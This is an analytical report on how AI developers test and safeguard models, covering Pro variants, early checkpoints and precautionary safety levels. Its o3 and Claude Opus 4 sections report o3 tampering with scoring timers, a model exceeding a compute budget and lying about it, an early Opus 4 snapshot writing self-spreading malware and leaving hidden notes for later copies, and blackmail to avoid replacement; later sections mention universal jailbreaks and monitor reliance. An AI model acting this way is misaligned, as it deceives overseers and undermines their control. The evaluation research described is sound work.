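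In one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded in any of 12 attempts. This scoring is at least as generous as testing a system that makes several attempts and has to pick one without knowing which is right. OpenAI did not repeat the exercises with GPT-5.5 Pro because the ordinary model's scores were already close to the maximum. It did run both versions on a different test, which measures how reliably a model can break into web applications on a single attempt, and both did slightly better than earlier models.

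### OpenAI's practice since GPT-5.4

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro came out, also covers GPT-5.5 Pro and names it in the introduction. According to the card, OpenAI generally uses the ordinary model's results for both versions, but tests Pro separately if it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". The next day, OpenAI added information about the safeguards for both versions when programmers use them.

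This partly returns to what OpenAI did for GPT-5, but it is clearer than a card that leaves readers to guess whether Pro is covered. It also resembles the 2011 banking guidance, under which a bank separately lists any model variant that needs its own validation. OpenAI still decides for itself which risks the Pro setting could affect, and it gives Pro scores for only some of the tests.

OpenAI has also begun to report more about the effect of extra computing. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, shows how results change as a model spends more effort on a problem, instead of giving a single score. The *GPT-5.6 August Update* says that OpenAI ran capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This makes it harder to overlook a powerful setting, but it does not automatically cover a Pro version, because thinking for longer is different from running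 several attempts at once.

In the same July card, OpenAI applies one system's tests to others in a sounder way. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and OpenAI ran its most demanding cyber test on Sol, the strongest. Sol could not produce a working attack of critical severity against well-protected software, so OpenAI concluded that the two smaller models had not reached the Critical threshold either. It checked that they were weaker at hacking by comparing all three on simpler exercises. With o3-pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, by contrast, OpenAI had published tests of the weaker system and released the stronger one as well.

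On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covering a new product called "dots", which are agents that run continuously and use GPT-6 Astra. The model already had a long card, so a strict reading of the argument from a safe underlying model would have made the appendix unnecessary.

A Pro version of Astra was also due to go to paying customers, according to The Next Web (2026). Astra had already reached the Critical threshold for cyber-attacks, the highest in OpenAI's framework, so comparing the Pro version's scores with a threshold cannot show whether it needs stronger protection. OpenAI would have to test whether the safeguards it designed for Astra still hold when an attacker can use the Pro version's extra computing.

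## OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4: tests run on earlier versions

Even a company that releases a single system, with no Pro version or Deep Think mode, may have tested an earlier version of it. In spring 2025, outside evaluators tested early checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and customers later received different checkpoints. How well such test results apply to the released model depends on what changed in between and whether anyone checked.

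### Why the versions differ

The slowest tests take weeks, and a company rarely wants to leave a finished model unused that long, so it starts testing while engineers are still training the model. The engineers may be improving its coding skills, teaching it to refuse harmful requests or correcting faults that the tests have just revealed. Early access gives outside evaluators more time, but the version they test may still change.

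Early testing also has advantages, since engineers can still fix what the testers find. According to the summary in OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3, METR argued after examining the model that tests of a fully trained model support only limited assurances about safety, and that testing during development may be important for stronger ones.

Sometimes the tested and released versions differ only slightly, and the developer explains the difference. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes a "near-final" checkpoint and a launched one that shared the same base model. The launched version had "small incremental post training improvements". OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint for attacks by human testers and for two studies of how well the model persuades people, and ran every other test on the launched model. OpenAI judged that the earlier results remained valid, but the introductory part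 of the card gives no measurements to support this.

### Which way the results can mislead

Tests on an early checkpoint usually understate the released model's abilities, because further training tends to add to them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues make this point in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Understating abilities is more dangerous than overstating them, because it can hide the fact that a model has crossed a threshold.

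Tests on an earlier version can also make the released model seem more capable than it is. In December 2024, OpenAI let the nonprofit ARC Prize test a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that is older and easier than ARC-AGI-2 and measures reasoning rather than danger. The preview scored 76 per cent with limited computing and 88 per cent with much more. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025 scored 41 per cent on its low setting and 53 per cent on its medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that users could not get as much computing as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 per cent of the puzzle dataset.

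Safety training complicates the comparison because it can lower a model's score without removing the ability being tested. A version of o3 that OpenAI had trained to comply with any request scored above 20 per cent on questions about each of the five stages of making a biological weapon. The launch candidates refused every question about operational planning.

Because of this gap, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to test a model both with and without its safeguards. If the version without safeguards has no dangerous abilities, weak refusals do little harm for now. If it has them, safety depends on the safeguards, which testers can assess only on a version that includes them. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both sets of results. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported dangerous-capability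 tests only with safeguards, while Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 without stating how often it still refused. OpenAI reported both for o1. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to models with safeguards.

McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored lower on two chemical and biological tests without its safeguards than with them, perhaps because the extra training that made it compliant also made it slightly worse at the subject. A cautious company would therefore use the higher of the two scores.

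### How OpenAI tested o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Earlier that month, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with six months of testing for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

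The Financial Times also reported that the tests often used earlier checkpoints instead of the final models. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the newspaper that it was bad practice to release a model different from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it launched.

Unless OpenAI delays a release, it can't fully address both the complaint about time and the complaint about versions. Evaluators who start earlier have longer to work but test a less finished model, while those who wait for the final version have only the days left before launch. OpenAI can reduce the problem by repeating the quickest tests on the final model, as it did for o3.

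| Test of o3 | Version tested |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated tests for dangerous capabilities | Checkpoints throughout training, then a final round on the launch candidate |
| METR's tests of how well the model works on its own | Earlier checkpoints, over 15 days |
| Apollo Research on deception; Pattern Labs on hacking | Early checkpoints and launch candidates available; the version behind each result not stated |
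| Human testers looking for unsafe answers about images | Several near-final checkpoints, with the results pooled |

The final round of automated tests strongly supports OpenAI's reply. If later training had made o3 much better at, say, biology, those scores would probably have shown it. OpenAI also placed o3 below every High threshold, so the model is a weak example of a release exception, even if the testing was too hurried.

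The reply is less convincing for the tests that OpenAI did not repeat. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 per cent of its task attempts. In one exercise, where the model had to make a calculation run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. A tendency to cheat can grow or shrink with a little more training, and automated tests of knowledge about viruses would not reveal the change. OpenAI's summary of this work does not compare the checkpoints METR tested with the launched model. METR did not think its results showed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it stressed the need for more robust testing.

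METR had 15 days, longer than the "less than a week" that some testers described to the newspaper, but it had to cover both o3 and the smaller o4-mini in that time. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training, so the number of days between finishing a model and launching it understates the total testing. That number better measures how long people had to study the final model and think about the results.

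METR asked for more information when it evaluated GPT-5 later that year. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist", and that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such a checklist takes little effort and can help an evaluator find out whether the released model will be notably more capable than the tested one, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer's answers.

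### Apollo's warning about an early Claude Opus 4

An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 produced the alarming result. Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive the people they work for. It usually gives a model a goal, strongly encourages the model to pursue it, and then puts an obstacle in the way. In one of its tests of o3 and o4-mini, a model with a budget of 100 computing credits raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator it had stayed within the original limit.

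Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 to test and published the results in the model's system card in May 2025. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release the snapshot, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself to frustrate its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

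Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its tests of early versions. It attributed the problem largely to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything. Anthropic trained the model further and reported that this had largely solved the problem. It released the later version on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse, which it had added for unrelated reasons.

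Apollo's advice concerned a version that customers never received, so Anthropic did not release a model against that advice. Early testing worked as it should in this case. Apollo found a serious fault while Anthropic could still correct it, and Anthropic then published a warning it could have withheld.

The evidence that Anthropic corrected the fault is weaker than the evidence that the fault existed. Anthropic relied mainly on its own assessment, in which it found no sign of coherent hidden goals. It also reported that Claude Opus 4 would often attempt blackmail in a fictional scenario where an engineer planned to replace it. Reporting this unflattering result makes the assessment more credible, but Anthropic was judging its own fix to a model it wanted to release. Bank examiners look for independent confirmation of a fix, which here would have required Apollo to run the same tests on the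 final version and publish both sets of results.

### What a developer should report about an untested version

McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, set out what a developer should disclose when the tested and released versions differ. At a minimum, the developer should say which versions it tested, which of them, if any, were identical to the released one, and whether each had all its safeguards, some of them or only a minimal set. It should also label each result with the version that produced it.

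If a developer ran a test only on other versions of a model, it must estimate how much the released model's capability differs from that of the tested versions to get full credit. No established method exists for this. The developer could run both versions on a test that neither has mastered, or describe the additional training and its probable effect. A short description in words is enough.

Running a quick test on both versions of a model could help a company judge whether an earlier result still applies. Suppose a company treats a score of 50 per cent in a six-week laboratory study as a warning sign, and its January checkpoint scores 42 per cent. The company cannot repeat the study on the February version before release, but it can run a one-day automated biology test on both versions. If January scores 60 per cent on the quick test and February scores 61, the January study result is probably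 still a fair guide. If February scores 75, the released model may well have crossed the warning level, and the company should repeat at least part of the study. The comparison depends on how closely results on the two tests are related, so it helps to choose a quick test of similar skills.

OpenAI's card for o3-mini did fairly well by this standard, since it named both checkpoints, said which tests were run on each and described how they differed. OpenAI's account of METR's work on o3 did worse because it specified only "earlier checkpoints". But the requirement is easy to meet, and a company could get full credit with an optimistic sentence about minor improvements. The standard covers the quality of reporting, not whether the testing was adequate. Developers should also state under the standard how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, which would have helped settle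 the argument about o3.

In November 2025, as part of its review of biological and chemical testing, the Future of Life Institute recorded whether companies had run their final rounds of safety tests on the version they released.

| Company | Model | Final tests on the released version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Apparently yes |
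| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Not stated |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3-Max | Not stated |

A "yes" does not mean that the tests were good. The institute lists no details of Z.ai's biological or chemical tests but describes Google DeepMind's at some length. A company marked "Not stated" may still have tested the right version, but a customer cannot tell whether the published scores belong to the product on sale.

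### Matching a test to the model people use

Even if a company tests the final version, outsiders may be unable to confirm that they are using it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines whether public information is enough to confirm this. It scores nine companies that offer their own models to programmers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions cover matters such as version names, records of changes and safety tests.

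One person scored all the companies using public documents and ordinary access to the models. A co-author then audited the evidence behind the scores but did not score the companies independently. When no company met a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording a zero. These precautions make the zeros fairly reliable, though a second independent rater might have judged some borderline cases differently.

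| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way to select a version that will not change | 5 |
| Names the exact version it tested, in a form programmers can request | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match a model's response to the tests of that version | 0 |

Anthropic does name the tested version, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores poorly describe the model that customers use. A system card could report both the highest score and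 the released model's score, and label each.

The researchers use GPT-5 as a worked example because OpenAI documented it thoroughly. The system card reports safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are product-line names. A programmer can request a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but OpenAI does not specify in the card which dated version produced the results. An auditor with both the card and access to the model therefore cannot match the results to a dated version. Although the Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with testing the released version of GPT-5, a customer cannot confirm that the version now in use is the one tested.

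The problem grows after release, because a name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months. Chatbot users have even less information than programmers, because none of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot runs. A company can also change the filters or standing instructions without changing the weights. The same model may also behave differently depending on who hosts it. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI does not apply when it serves them directly.

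Outsiders could test the served model and compare their results with the published ones, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that may discourage this. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. The other five forbid customers from using their models to compete with them, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

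### Whether a permanent link is practical

Some hosting companies already provide some of the information needed to match a test result to a model version. Replicate identifies each version by a *content hash*, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if even one number in them changes. An evaluator can record the code during a test and check it again months later, and older versions remain available under their own codes. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts in the sample that discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model, a setting that can affect the model's answers.

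These examples show that companies could publish more than they do, but not that a closed model would be as easy to verify. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic cannot inspect the files, so they would have to take a published code on trust. The code would still be useful, because an auditor or regulator with access could later check it against the company's records, and a false code would be hard to explain as a mistake. It would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions, unless the company listed those separately.

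A permanent record does not settle which changes are large enough to require new tests, so Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different changes. A large rise in capability, a marked change in how often the model refuses requests, or a new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in ordinary behaviour would require the company to update its documents. A change to a component such as a filter or a system prompt would require a public log entry within a fixed period.

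The researchers offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and concede that companies might tune their models to pass the chosen tests while other behaviour drifted. Requiring paperwork for every change would also make it harder for companies to make quick repairs. The log entry is the least burdensome of the three duties and would most immediately help someone relying on an old system card. A hospital or bank that saw an entry for a new filter could rerun its own checks that day, without waiting for the company to decide whether the change was important enough to re-evaluate.

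## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: stronger safeguards when tests are inconclusive

A company can test the exact model it plans to sell and still not learn whether the model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without establishing whether it could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent without settling much the same question. Both companies used *precautionary safeguards*, meaning they applied the safeguards of a higher level because their tests could not rule out that the model had reached it.

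### The doubt about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. It designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

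Anthropic explained at the release of Claude Opus 4 that its policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3 at all. Releasing it with those safeguards therefore followed the company's rules and was not a release exception.

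The doubt came from mixed results. Anthropic mostly used "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it is above it. Proving that would take harder "rule-in" tests, which usually involve trials with people.

In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. This was close to, but within, the limit of 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable. With such small groups, the result was weak evidence that the model was below the limit. If the control group had averaged 22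 per cent, the same score for the Opus 4 group would have exceeded it.

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
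| Questions on biological weapons | Concern if better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Concern if a complete, workable design evades several checks | Not achieved | Not achieved |

The most worrying results came from the virology tasks, which required the model to work through the steps of acquiring a virus, including laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on one of these tasks, and Deloitte's experts found that it substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. But everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical error, and the model outperformed experts on slightly fewer of the weapons questions than Claude Sonnet 3.7 had.

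Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2, although its virology scores were in the middle range that called for more evaluation. The planning trial supported that decision but tested an earlier and probably weaker snapshot of the model. Anthropic therefore relied partly on judgement to decide which models it could clear.

The planning trial may not have been able to confirm the danger. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control score would be 125 per cent. Unless scores can exceed 100 per cent, which Anthropic does not specify, even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the control, short of the upper limit on that measure. The trial could then only clear a model or leave it in doubt.

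### How Anthropic excluded ASL-4

Anthropic also had to show that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, because otherwise applying ASL-3 as a precaution would not have been enough. It reserved ASL-4 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons.

On questions about creative biological engineering, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had no clear pass mark for this test and called the result weak evidence. It also warned that comparing each model with its predecessor could hide a gradual approach to a threshold. Results on four of six computational biology tasks were clearly below the level of concern. On one of the other two, half the answers from the two new models were above the lower limit, though Anthropic found that models could get some answers from published papers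 instead of working them out.

One outside expert also spent two days testing whether the model could help specialists develop new biological threats. The expert found that it gave some help in at least one area, but judged it about as capable as Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 was still far from the threshold. That conclusion was reasonable, but it rested largely on Sonnet 3.7 also having been far from the threshold.

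### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The main new protection was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that reliably get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. A trick that works only once is much less useful to someone building a weapon, who would need help with many steps over a long period.

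Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks after release. It paid outside researchers to report them, searched conversations for attacks the classifiers had missed, and planned to fix each weakness within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could obtain exemptions for legitimate research.

Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without any filters. For example, employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and that permission expired automatically. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, so that copying the very large weight files would take long enough for staff to notice. Its activation report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the remaining security work, which means some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

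Eight days before the release, Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet. The company was about to have to meet that standard for the first time. According to Anthropic's published version history, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees who can request access to systems that handle the weights.

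### The "High" label for ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025 and treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the company's threshold for meaningful help to a novice. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could give such help.

OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, so a series of small improvements could take a model across it even if no single step looked important. The test results were consistent with this. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, ChatGPT agent scored below the experts' combined standard of 80 per cent, as earlier models had. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly,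 while o3 had averaged 1.5. SecureBio's testers also thought the agent's ability to combine many sources would be useful to an attacker.

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but it does not settle whether the model was dangerous. Participants took one quiz with ordinary internet resources and another with ChatGPT agent. The average score on the plant toxin quiz was 44.7 per cent without the agent and 50.5 per cent with it. On the anthrax quiz, it was 37.8 per cent without the agent and 36.9 per cent with it. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one. Participants also used a version of the product with safeguards, whereas Anthropic had removed them for its trial, so OpenAI's result is better evidence about the safeguards than about the model's underlying ability.

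| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear improvement on several biology tests; ASL-3 not ruled out | Small improvements on models already near the threshold |
| Basis for the decision | Policy applied ASL-3 unless the model was clearly below the threshold | Recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Filtering | Classifiers on requests and answers | A topic filter, then a reasoning model, on requests, tool use and answers |
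| Exemptions for researchers | Available at release | In preparation |
| Security of the weights | Measures matched to each ASL-3 requirement | General description |
| Condition for lifting | Finding that the model is below the threshold | None stated |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None |

The two companies' filters were similar, but OpenAI said less about security. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, objects that OpenAI did not state whether it had the security controls that its framework requires at the High level. The review adds that outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim, because the standard is so vague.

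### When precaution beats waiting for better tests

A company with inconclusive results can release the model without extra safeguards, release it with them, or hold it back until better tests are ready. The table uses invented figures for a single month. It assumes that a dangerous model released without safeguards would cause an expected 1,000 units of harm, that safeguards would lose users 1 unit of benefit through refused requests, and that a month's delay would lose them 10 units.

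| Choice | Cost if the model is not dangerous | Cost if it is dangerous | Average cost if the chance of danger is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, safeguards off | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Release, safeguards on, stopping 95% of the harm | 1 | 51 | 6 |
| Release, safeguards on, stopping 80% of the harm | 1 | 201 | 21 |
| Hold the model back | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the safeguards stop 95 per cent of the harm, releasing the model with them is the best choice. The company does not need to know whether the model is dangerous because, like a bank's cap on lending, the safeguards have little downside if it is not and prevent a great deal of harm if it is.

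If the safeguards stop only 80 per cent, holding the model back is better. At 91 per cent, the two choices are equally good. So the company can leave the model's abilities uncertain only if it has good evidence of how well the safeguards work.

OpenAI published more of this evidence than most companies do. With only its training as a safeguard, the model replied safely 87.9 per cent of the time to hard questions from biologists trying to get dangerous answers. The topic filter caught 96 per cent of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8 per cent of dangerous material in a set of difficult cases. If the layers failed independently, about 2.4 per cent of attempts would get through all of them. But an attack that gets past one layer may also get past the others, and a universal jailbreak would raise the success rate for every question at once.

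The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed all seven but had not yet shared the updated system with the institute for further tests when it published the system card. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the system for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine much of the rest.

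The table also shows why a small doubt about ASL-4 matters more than a large one about ASL-3. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model could help a state design a new kind of weapon, that such help would cause 100,000 units of harm, and that the safeguards would not stop a state. This adds 100 units to the average harm from release, far more than the loss from waiting.

The precaution inconveniences legitimate users whether or not the model is dangerous. In OpenAI's difficult cases, about 35 of every 100 items the reasoning monitor flagged were acceptable. The share in ordinary use would be different, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted more mistaken blocks to catch more dangerous answers. During OpenAI's tests, biologists reported 25 cases in which the system seemed to refuse safe requests. A vaccine researcher could not apply for an exemption at launch, because OpenAI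 was still building its programme for trusted users.

### A sound response or a way to avoid an answer

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, examined eight developers' biological tests and thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They think a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret because written tests don't measure laboratory skill or access to equipment. Better evidence would require expensive experiments in real laboratories, and even those might not settle the question. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's label as the kind of precaution needed with new technologies.

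Staff at both companies gave similar reasons for the stronger safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company was not certain Claude Opus 4 posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

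A less favourable reading is that a precautionary label lets a company sell a model without ever finishing the assessment. Neither company set a date for deciding whether its model had crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are running, the company has little commercial reason to pay for a long study that might mainly confirm that it must keep them. Without that study, the public doesn't know whether the model crossed the threshold.

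For these two releases, the favourable reading is more convincing. The safeguards were in place on the day of release, and outsiders had attacked versions of them beforehand. The lack of a deadline also matters less here than when a bank uses an unvalidated model, because the stricter treatment stays in force until someone shows that it is unnecessary. After its previous release, Anthropic had decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model even if tests had not shown a need for them. This preparation made the precaution practical. If a company can't rule out that its model needs safeguards it hasn't prepared, it must either stop or argue that the doubt is small.

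### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, described that second situation at the company. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

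He was talking mainly about the levels above ASL-3. He considered ASL-3's protection against jailbreaks a partial success, because a difficult but achievable public goal had made many teams work together on it. The higher levels were widely understood to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. GovAI lists this incentive among the reasons for the new policy and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

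Karnofsky was defending a change he had promoted for about a year, so his account is not neutral. But he was also admitting something that reflects poorly on his employer, and his account fits the evidence on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic readily accepted doubt about ASL-3, for which it was prepared, but relied on much weaker tests to dismiss doubt about ASL-4. This doesn't show that the ASL-4 conclusion was wrong, but it suggests that outsiders should most closely examine any finding that a model is *below* the next level, because an error there would be most convenient for the company.

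### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It had first adopted these protections as a precaution.

The larger change was at the next level, which covers new weapons that could cause far more deaths than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably misuse or steal its models. Anthropic's own, more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

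An inconclusive test at that level therefore no longer stops a release automatically. Anthropic must instead describe the risk in its regular Risk Reports and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create similar risks, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead over competitors, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

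This reduces the incentive to deny that a model is dangerous, because admitting it has fewer consequences for the company. It also removes much of the protection that used to follow such an admission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on whether Anthropic's reports are more candid than its threshold decisions were, and on whether outsiders can act on them. Outside review is required only if a report covers extremely capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

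### What happened to the labels

By February 2026, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor removed the original label. Karnofsky said that month that more than nine months of work, including a large randomised trial, had produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company still could not make a good enough case that it was low. If Anthropic had waited for a conclusive result before releasing Claude Opus 4, the model would still have been unreleased at that point.

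In the meantime, Anthropic shifted its focus to the next level, ASL-4. The biology section of the system card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.1, begins with tests to rule out ASL-4 and lists the ASL-3 tests as additional. OpenAI also kept its High label for biology, applying it to the main reasoning model in GPT-5 three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence. The evidence has since become somewhat stronger, because in April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly passed what appears to be the same test of practical knowledge that ChatGPT agent had failed. But GPT-5.5 Pro is a much later system, so its result does not show that the 2025 label was correct.

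The three largest developers now respond differently to inconclusive tests. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections in place and relies on written risk assessments for anything more dangerous. It has extended this approach to automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy required that kind of analysis only for models that had crossed that threshold.

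OpenAI leaves the decision to its advisory group, which can recommend a higher label without proof. Astra was a doubtful case in August 2026 before OpenAI placed it at the Critical level for cyber-attacks. Google DeepMind relies on its alert thresholds. After Gemini 2.5 Pro set off a cyber alert, Google did not treat the model as having crossed the critical level. An alert therefore leads to less immediate protection than a precautionary label, unless the company already has the safeguards running.

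A label also protects people only if the company applies all the safeguards the label requires. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its first High label for cybersecurity in February 2026, critics argued that some of these safeguards were missing.

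## GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1: required safeguards replaced, postponed or read as not applying

If a company lacks a safeguard that its rules require, it can use a different one, promise to finish the work later, or interpret the rule so that it does not apply. OpenAI did all three to some extent when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026.

### What OpenAI's framework required

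OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents the model's High label as a precaution. The model had reached the preset score on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High. In the most realistic test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

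Under the framework, OpenAI must then secure the model's weights and guard against malicious users and *misalignment*, meaning that the model causes harm without anyone asking it to. The dispute is about misalignment. Because the rule covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, the missing safeguard would have protected the company's own systems first, and its customers only indirectly.

| Question | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
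|---|---|---|
| What does a High cyber label require? | "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | Such safeguards only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
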